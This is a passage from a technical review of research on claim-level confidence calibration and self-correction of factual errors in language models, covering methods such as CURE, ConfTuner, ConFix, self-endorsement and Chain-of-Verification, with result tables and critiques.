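Yuan and colleagues also found that confidence varies widely within an answer, and that the outliers are mostly claims with unusually low scores. This finding matters most for correction, which depends on trusting some claims and doubting others. The evidence is a plot of ten answers per model and dataset, and the finding can't be tested with the averages in the table. A wide spread also doesn't show that the low-scoring claims are false, because random scores would be spread out too. Studies that measure ranking provide better evidence of that, such as the claim-level AUROCs of up to 0.79 that Bouchard and colleagues obtained with sampling.

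### Calibration without the averaging

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) gives a fairer test of whether claims are harder to calibrate than whole answers. It compares expected calibration error (ECE) over claims, without weighting them by relevance, with ECE over whole answers. The experiments covered seven models from the Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families. GPT-4o split their answers into claims and checked each claim against Wikipedia and Google results.

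Calibration error was almost always higher over claims than over answers, so averaging the claims in an answer can hide much of it. When Mistral 7B judged claims from its own biographies with the surrounding text in view, P(True) had an ECE of 0.248 over claims but only 0.083 over answers. Yuan and colleagues were therefore probably right that calibration is harder at the claim level, although F-ECE is a poor way to show it. Sampling consistency was the best calibrated signal on biographies, with claim-level ECEs of 0.10 to 0.14 for the three smallest models.

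In the same experiments, the signal with the lower ECE did not always rank claims better. On LongFact, Llama 3 8B's stated ratings had an ECE of 0.035, compared with 0.085 for sampling consistency. But sampling consistency ranked true claims above false ones more reliably, with an AUROC of 0.77 against 0.67.

### CURE: training on confidence and accuracy separately

Prompting alone leaves these errors in place, so several groups have trained models to give better scores. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, present CURE, which trains a model to reason about a question and then list its claims, each with a confidence score. Training has three stages:

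1. The model learns the format from about 3,000 examples. A checker that uses search has verified their claims, and another model has corrected their confidence scores. Reinforcement learning then rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.
2. The model learns to prefer the better of two versions of its own output. Both contain the same claims, but one has confidence scores corrected to match the checker's verdicts.
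3. Reinforcement learning rewards true claims. The reward is applied only to the words of the claims, which leaves the confidence scores from stage 2 largely undisturbed.

The reward in the third stage is

$$r = \sum_{k}(z_k - 0.6),$$

where $z_k$ is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. A true claim earns 0.4 and a false one costs 0.6, so adding a claim pays only if it has more than a 60% chance of being true. In use, the system drops claims with confidence below 0.8 and writes the final answer from the rest. It needs no search at that point, although its training did.

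With Llama 3.1 8B as the starting model, CURE raised accuracy from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. An earlier reinforcement learning method that rewarded factuality without training confidence reached 79.4% and 47.1%. The AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67 on LongFact and from 0.54 to 0.67 on FactBench, a set of prompts that tend to cause hallucinations. The results for biographies are less clear:

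| Model after each step | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.1 8B | 45.7% | 0.124 | 0.691 |
| Format examples | 51.5% | 0.361 | 0.620 |
| Relevance and format rewards | 49.2% | 0.438 | 0.618 |
| Confidence training | 64.7% | 0.195 | 0.688 |
| Rewards for true claims | 65.9% | 0.189 | 0.676 |

The first stage made calibration much worse, and confidence training reversed most of that damage but did not improve on the original model. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's low ECE to its uniformly low confidence, which happened to match its low accuracy. That does not explain why its AUROC was also slightly higher. The comparison is imperfect because the original model's scores came from token probabilities and applied to different claims.

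Accuracy rose by 15.5 points during confidence training, even though that stage compares outputs containing the same claims. Much of the gain probably comes from better filtering, since more of the false claims would now have confidence below 0.8 and be removed. Liu and Wang report that CURE's recall stayed competitive with the original model's on a fourth benchmark, so the gain does not seem to come just from making answers very short.

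A model rewarded for accuracy and calibration together learned to be confident about everything as training made more of its claims true. About 95% of its confidence scores exceeded 0.9. On FactBench, the best version trained this way nearly matched CURE's accuracy, at 83.9% against 84.4%, but its AUROC was lower, at 0.62 against 0.67. Reinforcement learning on calibration alone did no better. It compares whole outputs that make different claims, so differences in whether the claims are true outweigh differences in how well the confidence scores match their accuracy. Stage 2 avoids this problem by pairing outputs that make the same claims.

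*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes ReDoubt, which also separates the two goals but trains accuracy first and confidence afterwards.

### Learning claim confidence from the final answer

CURE needs a verdict on every claim, which takes a lot of resources. In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to train a model's confidence in individual claims using maths problems where only the final answer had a label. They wanted a model that answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold the user chooses.

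Telling the model the threshold during training did not work, because its rate of refusal hardly responded to the number. So they had the model state a confidence $p$ and averaged the reward over all thresholds from 0 to 1. If $v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is

$$R = 2pv - p^2 = v - (p - v)^2.$$

If the model states confidence $p$ in an answer that has probability $q$ of being right, its expected reward is $2pq - p^2$. This is highest at $p = q$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right.

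To apply this reward to a solution with many steps, the method must combine the confidence in each step into one number. Multiplying them reflects the fact that a solution is right only if every step is, but it can hide overconfidence in individual steps. For example, ten steps at 0.8 multiply to 0.11, which is a reasonable confidence for a wrong solution. Training then does little to lower any of the ten scores, even though 0.8 may be much too high for the faulty steps. Multiplying also assumes that errors in different steps are independent, but they tend to occur together.

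The alternative is to use the lowest step score as the overall confidence. For an overall confidence of 0.11, the model must then give at least one step a score of 0.11, ideally the step most likely to be wrong. Wu and colleagues compared the two methods on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard maths problems, using the small model Qwen3-4B. GPT-5 judged whether each step was correct.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | AUROC for steps | Calibration error for steps | AUROC for whole solutions |
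|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Trained on the product | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.88 |
| Trained on the minimum | 0.79 | 0.26 | 0.86 |

The calibration error is a smoothed form of ECE. The product was slightly better for whole solutions and clearly worse for steps, as expected from the argument. A method that looks well calibrated on answers can therefore still be overconfident about individual claims.

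Neither rule carries over easily to biographies, because a biography has no single final result to learn from. One wrong date does not make its other claims false, whereas one bad step can ruin a proof. Wu and colleagues trained a related version on confidence in whole maths answers and tested it on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions. AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, while accuracy stayed near 6%. The model's confidence had become better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it was still far too high.

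### Training on the model's own doubt

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained a model to decline questions without using correctness labels. They recorded the average log probability that the model gave to the tokens of each of its short answers. They then trained it to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest scores and to repeat its original answers to the rest. For comparison, they trained another version using correctness labels to decide which questions it should decline.

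The tests used six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and 700 trivia questions. When the versions trained with and without labels were set to answer a similar share of questions, the researchers detected no difference in error rates on any model. Llama 3.1 8B got 44.5% of its answers wrong before training, 14.9% after training with labels, and 16.4% after training without them. But its label-free version answered only 38% of the questions, and the label-free versions of the other five models answered between 8% and 28%.

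This training teaches a model to act on its confidence but does not make that confidence more accurate. Applying a threshold to the original probabilities could give a similar result. The method also reinforces some errors, because wrong answers with high scores become training targets. Asaria and colleagues report that such answers made up 36% of all items. They presumably used a looser threshold for this figure, since the error rates and coverage above imply wrong answers to only 2% to 7% of questions. They did not test long answers.

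### Whether better calibration leads to better correction

Yuan and colleagues argue that ConFix, their correction method, works only when the model is well calibrated. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, offer a more direct test of this idea, though on whole answers rather than claims. ConfTuner trains a model to state a confidence after its answer, using the probabilities $q_i$ that the model gives to each possible score $i$ from 0 to $N$. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, it minimises

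$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i\left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2.$$

If the answer is wrong, ConfTuner's loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on a score of 0. Over many questions, it is lowest when the model states the score closest to its real chance of being right. Training used 2,000 questions and took about four minutes on four graphics processors. Over five datasets, the average ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.28 to 0.11 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.67. On the same model, P(True), which needs no training, ranked the answers about as well, with an AUROC of 0.67, but its scores were far less accurate, with an ECE of 0.34.

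In the correction test, Qwen2.5 7B kept answers with a confidence above 0.5 and revised those below it, without any outside information. HotpotQA questions require combining several facts, and TruthfulQA questions invite common misconceptions. LACIE and SaySelf are earlier methods of confidence training.

| Model | HotpotQA, before and after revision | TruthfulQA, before and after revision |
|---|---|---|
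| Original | 28.3% → 28.0% | 41.0% → 40.5% |
| LACIE | 28.0% → 28.2% | 40.3% → 40.6% |
| SaySelf | 28.5% → 28.4% | 40.0% → 41.0% |
| ConfTuner | 28.3% → 29.3% | 40.9% → 42.5% |

The best calibrated model gained most, which supports the argument, but the gains are only 1.0 and 1.6 points and have no error bars. Calibration was still poor. ConfTuner's ECE for Qwen on HotpotQA was 0.42, down from 0.63, so many wrong answers probably had confidence scores above 0.5 and were not revised.

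It is also unclear from the totals how the improvement came about. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides self-correction into the ability to keep right answers and the ability to fix wrong ones. Better confidence scores can help a model keep right answers by preventing needless revisions, which Li and colleagues blame for the other models' weaker results. But a better score does not supply the missing fact when an answer is wrong.

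Another ConfTuner experiment suggests that this second ability was the main constraint. GPT-4o, a stronger model, revised 100 to 400 doubtful answers chosen using Llama 3.1 8B's confidence. For the same number of revisions, choosing answers by ConfTuner's scores rather than the original model's improved accuracy by up to 9.3% on HotpotQA and 5.5% on TruthfulQA. The two experiments took their scores from different models, so the figures are not directly comparable, but good scores seem to help more when the revising model knows more.

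## Revising doubtful claims with confident ones

In the ConfTuner test, the model's only guidance for revising was an instruction to refine its answer. ConFix gives the model the claims it is most confident in from the answer being revised. Yuan and colleagues reason that a single answer often mixes confident and doubtful claims, so the confident ones can serve as reference material, much as search results do in retrieval.

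### The algorithm

ConFix takes a question and a finished answer and goes through six steps.

1. Split the answer into $M$ claims and score each one with an internal confidence signal.
2. Set the threshold at the answer's own mean confidence, $\tau = \frac{1}{M}\sum_j \text{conf}_j$. Claims at or above $\tau$ become the reference list, and claims below it count as doubtful.
3. For each doubtful claim, prompt the model to list the "factors", meaning key elements such as a name, a place or a date.
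4. Show the model the doubtful claim, its factors and the reference list. The model either replaces one or more factors or returns "NoError".
5. Score the revised claim with the same signal as before.
6. Accept the revision if its confidence is higher than the original's. Otherwise, return to step 3. After $N$ failed attempts, leave the claim as it was.

In step 3, the model may replace 1921 with 1912, but the prompt forbids adding new content, such as a sentence about Morvik's later career. ConFix also has no option to delete a claim. If the model has low confidence in a claim and can't correct it, the claim stays in the answer with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

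The method needs no training. With P(True) or verbalised confidence, each attempt to correct a doubtful claim takes up to three model calls: one to list the factors, one to revise them and one to score the result.

### ConFix on the Morvik biography

The five claims have a mean confidence of 0.72, which becomes the threshold. The revisions in this table are invented.

| Claim | Confidence | Role | Outcome |
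|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Morvik was a Norwegian botanist. | 0.95 | Reference | Unchanged, true |
| 2. Morvik came from Bergen. | 0.90 | Reference | Unchanged, true |
| 3. Morvik studied in Copenhagen. | 0.85 | Reference | Unchanged, false |
| 4. Morvik wrote a flora of the Lofoten Islands. | 0.60 | Doubtful | "NoError", true |
| 5. The flora came out in 1921. | 0.30 | Doubtful | Changed to 1912 at 0.70, true |

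This run corrects the date without introducing an error. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have given the same result with less risk, because it would have left claim 4 alone. Under ConFix, the model might reason that a botanist from Bergen would write about the plants around Bergen, and replace "Lofoten Islands" with "Bergen region". If the model scored the new claim at 0.65, ConFix would accept the change and turn a true claim into a false one.

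ConFix could also have settled on the wrong date. If the model had first proposed 1919 and scored it at 0.35, ConFix would have accepted that year and stopped, because it accepts any revision that raises confidence. The false claim about Copenhagen is now on the reference list, where it can cause errors when the model revises other claims.

### When confident claims can help

A confident claim is useful if it makes one version of a doubtful claim more likely than another. For two candidate versions $a$ and $b$ and a reference claim $R$, Bayes' rule gives

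$$\frac{P(a \mid R)}{P(b \mid R)} = \frac{P(a)}{P(b)} \times \frac{P(R \mid a)}{P(R \mid b)}.$$

If $R$ is equally likely under both versions, the last ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. A Norwegian botanist from Bergen could have published a flora in 1912 as easily as in 1921, so the three references in the example provide almost no evidence about the date. If the model corrects the date to 1912, it is probably because it had a second chance to recall the year.

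Other references would help more. If the model were confident that Morvik died in 1915, a book published in 1921 would have to be posthumous, which makes the earlier date more likely. If there were also a singer called Elsa Morvik, the claim that this one was a botanist would help the model recall facts about the right person. If the model were confident that Morvik was born in 1890, it could recognize that a doubtful graduation date of 1895 was wrong.

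Revising with confident claims may help even though they come from the same model and add no new information, which is the main objection to the method. Some of these references were already in the context when the model wrote the doubtful claim, but a model writes from left to right, so any later ones were not. The reference list also leaves out the other doubtful claims, which might mislead the revision. And a model can fail to use information it has stored, as the gap between storage and recall in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 showed.

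An older experiment supports this reply. In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) asked Macaw, a question-answering model, yes-or-no questions about 85 animals and plants, in ten batches. With each new question, they showed the model three of its earlier answers. Macaw answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when it was also shown its earlier answer that a swallow is not a fish. The table gives F1 after the last batch.

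| Earlier answers shown with the question | F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 69.3 |
| About other species | about 72 |
| About the same species, chosen at random | 77.8 |
| About the same species, chosen for relevance | 79.5 |

Reminders about other species made no significant difference, so the gain came from the content of the reminders and not just from a longer prompt. The model also did better when answers from earlier batches, already improved by reminders, were used as reminders in later ones. When the researchers instead collected all the unaided answers first and then asked every question again with the relevant answers in the prompt, F1 reached only 74.5. ConFix resembles this weaker version because its references are claims from the first draft, although it filters them by confidence.

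Animals and plants are an easy case for this approach because dozens of other facts about a swallow follow from its being a bird. Very little else about Morvik follows from her having come from Bergen. Kassner and colleagues also saw reminders introduce errors. The model had correctly said that a poodle is a dog, but changed its answer when shown its earlier mistaken claim that a poodle is not a mammal.

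### How many errors ConFix found

Yuan and colleagues tested ConFix on the five models from their calibration study, all of which are now old, and reported how well each model detected false claims. The third column, calculated from their figures, gives the baseline accuracy a detector would get by calling every claim true.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy of flagging nothing | Precision | Recall |
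|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 83.29% | 81% | 87.89% | 13.71% |
| Llama 2 13B | 70.45% | 62% | 77.45% | 30.62% |
| Llama 2 7B | 64.26% | 62% | 67.86% | 13.35% |
| Vicuna 13B | 74.81% | 73% | 77.68% | 8.46% |
| Vicuna 7B | 60.06% | 60% | 99.90% | 0.15% |

The baseline follows from the share of claims that are false, $\pi$. With accuracy $A$, precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{1-R+R(1-P)/P},$$

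and a detector that flags nothing is right about the remaining $1-\pi$.

When GPT-3.5 flagged a claim, it was usually right, but it missed 86% of the false claims. Its accuracy was 83%, mainly because about 81% of its claims were true to begin with. Llama 2 13B had the highest recall but still missed more than two-thirds of the false claims. Vicuna 7B revised only two claims, too few to estimate its precision reliably.

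Recall is oddly low, because a threshold at the mean should mark many claims as doubtful. GPT-3.5 revised 108 claims. If these are roughly the ones it flagged, the figures imply that it made about 3,700 claims, of which about 690 were false. So it revised about 3% of its claims, although far more must have scored below the mean of their answers. Most of the doubtful claims probably dropped out at step 4, when the model returned "NoError", or at step 6, when a revision failed to raise confidence. Yuan and colleagues attribute the low recall to overconfidence but do not report how many claims dropped out at each step.

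### How many revisions were improvements

GPT-4 then compared each revised claim with the original. The counts below come from the published percentages.

| Model | Claims revised | Improved | Same | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 108 | 50 (46%) | 26 (24%) | 32 (30%) |
| Llama 2 13B | 418 | 223 (53%) | 82 (20%) | 113 (27%) |
| Llama 2 7B | 207 | 14 (7%) | 26 (13%) | 167 (81%) |
| Vicuna 13B | 83 | 41 (49%) | 24 (29%) | 18 (22%) |
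| Vicuna 7B | 2 | 1 (50%) | 1 (50%) | 0 |

For every model except Llama 2 7B, revisions improved more claims than they worsened. Yuan and colleagues conclude that ConFix can significantly improve a model that is well enough calibrated. But across all five models, 329 revisions improved a claim and 330 made it worse.

The effect on the whole set of claims was small even for the models that gained. GPT-3.5 had 18 more improvements than regressions among roughly 3,700 claims, a net gain of about half a percentage point. Llama 2 13B had the best result in the study, with a net gain of 110 among roughly 2,800 claims, or about four points.

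A revision could count as an improvement in this test while remaining false, because the prompt told GPT-4 to judge whether the new claim was more relevant to the question and overlapped less with the other claims, as well as whether it was more accurate. GPT-4 also relied on its own knowledge, without searching, and was not blinded to which version was the revision. The study does not count how many claims changed from false to true or from true to false.

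### Does poor calibration explain the failure?

Yuan and colleagues attribute the result for Llama 2 7B to poor calibration. ConFix uses confidence to choose the references and to accept the revisions, so it should fail when confidence does not match accuracy. This explanation can be checked against their calibration table, which gives each model's F-ECE (higher is worse) but has no P(True) scores for GPT-3.5.

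| Signal and dataset | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Vicuna 7B | Vicuna 13B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised, ASQA | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Verbalised, LongFact | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| P(True), ASQA | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 | – |
| P(True), LongFact | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.12 | – |
| Sampling, ASQA | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Sampling, LongFact | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

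The explanation fits LongFact, where Llama 2 7B has the highest error with all three signals. It does not fit ASQA, where Llama 2 7B is never the worst calibrated and is close to Llama 2 13B on two signals and better on the third. Yet 81% of its revisions made claims worse, compared with 27% for Llama 2 13B. Yuan and colleagues do not say which dataset or signal the correction test used, so we can't tell from the table whether the explanation holds. GPT-3.5, the best calibrated of the other models, had a smaller share of improvements than either 13-billion-parameter model.

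F-ECE is also the wrong measure for this purpose, because the acceptance test depends only on whether the better version of a claim gets the higher score.

The detection figures suggest another explanation. About two-thirds of the claims that Llama 2 7B flagged were false. If it revised roughly those claims, only about 67 of the 207 were true beforehand, so at least 100 of the 167 regressions must have started from false claims. A false claim can get worse by acquiring another error, becoming less relevant or repeating another claim. The small model may have handled the editing task badly, for instance by copying text from the reference list into the claim it was revising. This is a guess, but it would explain why the gap between the two Llama models is much larger than the difference in their calibration.

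Better calibration probably helps, but the gains in the ConfTuner experiment were far too small to support the claim that calibration determines whether ConFix succeeds.

### The threshold

The mean is a practical threshold because it adapts to each answer's scores. Some models tend to give higher scores than others, so a fixed cut-off of 0.5 might flag half of one model's claims and almost none of another's.

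However, ConFix always marks at least one claim as doubtful unless all the claims have the same score. If an answer has five true claims with confidence scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 and 0.90, the mean is 0.96, so ConFix sends the last claim for revision despite its high score. The opposite problem arises when every claim is false. With scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, the mean is 0.2, so ConFix uses three false claims as references for revising the other two.

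The first problem gets worse as models become more accurate. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula for the change in accuracy when a model revises only its doubtful answers. They state it for whole answers, but it applies equally to claims:

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,T\,r \;-\; a\,F\,d.$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy before revision. $T$ and $F$ are the shares of wrong and right claims that the system sends for revision, $r$ is the share of those wrong claims that it repairs, and $d$ is the share of those right claims that it damages. Revision raises accuracy only if

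$$\frac{T}{F} > \frac{a\,d}{(1-a)\,r}.$$

If revision corrects half of the wrong claims it receives and makes a fifth of the right ones wrong, the benefit depends on which claims are sent. When 80% of the original claims are true, the system must send wrong claims for revision at more than 1.6 times the rate of right ones to increase the number of true claims. When 95% are true, it must send them at more than 7.6 times the rate. A system could respond with a stricter threshold, but ConFix can't because its threshold is the mean. It therefore depends on the model to return "NoError" whenever a claim is correct.

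### The acceptance test

ConFix accepts a revision if it scores higher than the original claim on the same confidence signal used to flag the original. Noise in the scores weakens this test, since even rewording the prompt shifts a model's stated confidence. ConFix also selects claims because their scores are low, and some of those scores are low by chance. Scoring the same claims again would tend to give higher numbers because of regression to the mean. A revision that changes nothing important can pass the test for this reason alone.

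Retrying adds to the problem. If a useless revision has a 30% chance of scoring higher by luck, three independent attempts have a 66% chance of producing at least one that does.

Confidence may also rise simply because the model has revised its answer. In experiments reported in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025), model uncertainty fell steadily over successive rounds of self-correction. Calibration error fell too, so at least some of the added confidence was justified. But if revision usually raises confidence, a higher score is weak evidence that any particular revision is right. For example, if ConFix followed its own rule, all 167 revisions that made claims worse in the Llama 2 7B results had received higher scores than the originals.

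Two changes would make the test stricter with little extra effort. The system could score the original claim again alongside the revision and accept the revision only if it scores clearly higher. It could also use different signals for the two steps, such as verbalised confidence to choose the doubtful claims and sampling consistency to accept the revisions.

Another problem is that ConFix's prompt for verbalised confidence shows the model the whole answer along with the claim. The formula for rescoring still refers to the original answer, so the model would rate "the flora came out in 1912" next to a text that gives the year as 1921, and could reject a good correction. The model could also rate a false claim highly because the surrounding text is consistent with it.

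Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Correction Can Amplify Hallucinations*, describe this second risk in models that work from images, audio and video. They argue that a model can approve its own errors if it sees its draft while checking it. Their system, TIGER, therefore lists the facts in the input and the facts in the draft separately and compares them. In a preliminary test, free-form descriptions of images mentioned absent objects about 2.6 times as often as lists of individual facts did. One free-form description said a wakeboarder's rope was attached to a boat that was not in the picture. This approach only partly applies to correction from memory, where the model has no image or other evidence separate from the draft. But a system could still score each claim without showing the model the rest of the answer.

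### The missing comparisons

The experiment had no control in which the model revised the same doubtful claims without the reference list, so it does not show that the confident claims made any difference. Perhaps GPT-3.5 would have improved 50 of 108 claims without the list. A further control with claims from an unrelated answer would separate the effect of the references from that of a longer prompt, as the reminders about other species did for Macaw. The study also lacks a comparison with retrieval, so it cannot show how much accuracy a system loses by relying on memory.

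The description of the tests is also incomplete. The study's abstract mentions four datasets and six models, but the text describes only two datasets and five models.

Telling a model which claims are doubtful can help it correct them, even without confident claims for reference. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o correct GPT-3's biographies from memory with no guidance, with a list of flagged sentences, or with a list of the false claims that FactSelfCheck had flagged. Compared with no guidance, the list of claims raised the share of factual sentences by 35.5% and cut the share of non-factual ones by 12.5%. The list of sentences raised the factual share by 10.6% and cut the non-factual share by 4.8%. ConFix also tells the model which claim is doubtful whenever it presents one for revision.

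These are relative changes. Combined with the reported refusal rates, they imply that the share of factual sentences rose from roughly 23% to 31%. Most sentences were still wrong, even though the correcting model was much stronger than the one that wrote the text.

### Rewriting from claims that several answers share

The best test of confident claims as context came out nine months before ConFix. In *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) had a model write ten biographies of the same person and split each into claims. The model then checked each claim against the other nine biographies. The claim's endorsement score was the share of those nine that supported it, a form of sampling consistency. After near-duplicates were removed, the model wrote a new biography with the highest-scoring claims as context.

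The researchers compared this with a plain instruction to refine the answer, which is close to the control ConFix lacks. They also tried simply choosing the biography with the highest average endorsement. The tests covered 183 people, and a small model checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: accuracy | Claims | Llama 2 70B: accuracy | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 53.2% | 16.8 | 63.1% | 20.0 |
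| Refine without references | 52.6% | 15.7 | 64.9% | 20.2 |
| Choose the best-endorsed answer | 58.2% | 15.9 | 66.5% | 19.4 |
| Rewrite from endorsed claims | 67.7% | 14.9 | 73.1% | 18.3 |

Revising without references did not help the smaller model and helped the larger one only a little. Rewriting from endorsed claims raised accuracy by 14.5 points for the smaller model and 10.0 for the larger, without making the answers much shorter. For Llama 2 7B, the figures imply that an average biography went from about 9 true and 8 false claims to about 10 true and 5 false, so the model did more than delete doubtful claims.

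This is much stronger evidence than the ConFix results, and it comes from a model that ConFix made worse, but it supports a different use of confident claims. Wang and colleagues collected them from ten answers, so the model's input included true claims that its first draft had left out. The model could also drop doubtful claims. ConFix uses only one draft and tries to repair a doubtful claim using claims about other things. Pooling and filtering could account for all of the gains from self-endorsement, even if no doubtful claim was repaired.

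The method requires a lot of computation. With ten biographies of about 17 claims each, checking every claim against the other nine biographies takes about 1,500 comparisons. Fewer samples may be enough for a stronger model, since Llama 2 70B reached 70.4% with only two. Self-endorsement also fails when the samples share an error, and the smaller model gave high endorsement to some false claims.

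*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) addresses the risk that the model adds new false claims during the rewrite. It presents models that write from a supplied list of claims and add no others. Combined with self-endorsement, such a model could in principle produce an answer containing only claims that the samples support.

### Later methods

No one appears to have published a test of ConFix on newer models. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* identifies the work of Yuan and colleagues as the most closely related to its own and covers GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but it only scores claims, without revising them.

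Other recent methods differ in the context they give the model during revision. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) includes a prompt that gives the model only one claim and its confidence score, with instructions to remove or generalise the uncertain parts. This prevents errors in other claims from spreading, but the model also loses any help that true claims could give. For reasoning tasks, *Reflective Confidence* (2025) stops the model when its confidence drops partway through a solution and prompts it for a correction with everything written so far still in context, including the low-confidence parts.

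The later method most similar to ConFix also deals with reasoning. *Beyond Answer Voting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents DDRG, which starts from three solutions to the same problem and the answer most of them give. It looks for places where the solutions disagree and has a separate model judge the conflicting claims without seeing the proposed final answers. If the verdict undermines the majority answer, DDRG removes the refuted claims and everything that depends on them. The original model then solves the problem again with the remaining claims and the new evidence as context.

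One example asks how many bees are outside a hive after 30 leave, 15 return and another 60 leave. One solution added 30 and 60 to get 90, while another subtracted the 15 first and got 75. Here the claims that pass the check nearly determine the answer. In mathematics each step constrains the next, so confident claims should be more useful there than in biography.

Even so, the gains were small. Compared with taking the majority answer, DDRG fixed 63 wrong answers and made 29 right ones wrong for Qwen2.5 7B, over 4,868 questions in mathematics, logic and medicine. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fixed 38 and made 7 wrong. Average accuracy over the five benchmarks rose by 0.65 points for Qwen and 0.41 for Llama. The judge was a larger model with 30 billion parameters, so some of that gain may reflect knowledge the original models did not have.

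Newer models also seem to benefit little from revising their own answers in general. Chen and colleagues tested this on the Qwen3.5 family, Gemma 4 12B and two much larger models, using tasks with short answers that a program can check. They found that much of the apparent gain from revision came from formatting. In these cases, the program found an answer only in the second response, so the score rose even if the model's underlying answer had not changed. In the five tests of the larger models, the total score rose by as much as 27.5 points. But when they counted only cases with a readable answer both times, revision had no net effect on accuracy in any of the five.

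They also calculated whether revising only the doubtful answers could do better. The smallest models made many errors, but their confidence did not identify those errors well enough. Confidence was a better signal in the more capable models, but they had almost nothing to gain from revision. Only one combination of model and task looked even marginally worthwhile, and its gain on fresh questions was negligible. None of these tests gave the model its own confident claims as references, so they do not rule out that ConFix could help current models.

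## Re-asking, flagging and softening doubtful claims

ConFix gives the model other claims from the same draft, which often contain little information about the doubtful one. Other methods instead give it fresh answers to separate questions, a list of suspect claims, or a confidence score along with permission to be vaguer.

### Chain-of-Verification

When asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton and Michael Bloomberg. When asked separately where each of them was born, it correctly answered Chicago and Boston. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, turned this observation into a procedure in which one model does all the work:

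1. Write a draft answer.
2. Write questions that would check the facts in the draft.
3. Answer those questions.
4. Write a final answer that takes the new answers into account.

The method treats a claim as doubtful when the fresh answer disagrees with the draft, without using a confidence score. The four variants differ mainly in the model's input during step 3. The last column gives the number of prompts for a draft with five questions, including the prompt that produces the draft.

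| Variant | What the model sees while answering | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | The draft, the questions and its earlier answers | 3 |
| Two-step | All the questions, without the draft | 4 |
| Factored | One question at a time, without the draft | 8 |
| Factor+revise | As in factored, but a further prompt then compares each answer with the draft | 13 |

Hiding the draft matters because language models tend to repeat text already in their context. If the model can see "She studied in Copenhagen", it will probably answer "Copenhagen" when asked where Morvik studied, even if it would have said "Uppsala" without seeing that sentence.

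Hiding the draft cannot help if the model has learned the wrong city. In the invented samples used to illustrate FactSelfCheck, four of five biographies named Copenhagen, so asking about the city separately would probably produce the same answer. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) raises this objection, particularly for specialised fields such as engineering.

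### Results on lists

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested the method on Llama 65B, an older model. One test had 56 questions such as "Who are some politicians who were born in Boston?" Only about 17% of the names in the model's drafts were right, but when asked about those names in separate questions, it answered about 70% correctly.

These two figures measure different tasks. Writing the list requires recalling which politicians were born in a city, while checking a name requires recalling only that politician's birthplace, which is probably easier. So the model often knew enough to reject a name it had just listed.

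| Version | Right names per list | Wrong names per list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

The two-step version removed 77% of the wrong names but also 36% of the right ones, about what one would expect from a check that is wrong 30% of the time. On average, about one name remained on each list, and it was usually wrong.

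In a harder test, the model had to list members of Wikipedia categories, such as Mexican animated horror films. Precision rose from 12% to 15% with the joint version and to 22% with the factored one, so most of the gain depended on hiding the draft.

The factored version was also more precise with open questions (22%) than with yes-or-no questions (19%). Dhuliawala and colleagues observed that ChatGPT tended to agree with a claim stated in a yes-or-no question whether or not it was true.

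Open questions can also fail by casting doubt on a true claim. In one of the paper's examples, a draft mentions the American annexation of Texas in 1845, the checking question is when Texas seceded from Mexico, and the answer is 1836. The paper treats this as an inconsistency that the model should detect, but secession and annexation were different events and both dates are right.

### Biographies and short answers

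The biography test used the FActScore measure. The last two columns here multiply the average number of claims by precision, so they are approximate.

| Version | Precision | Claims | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
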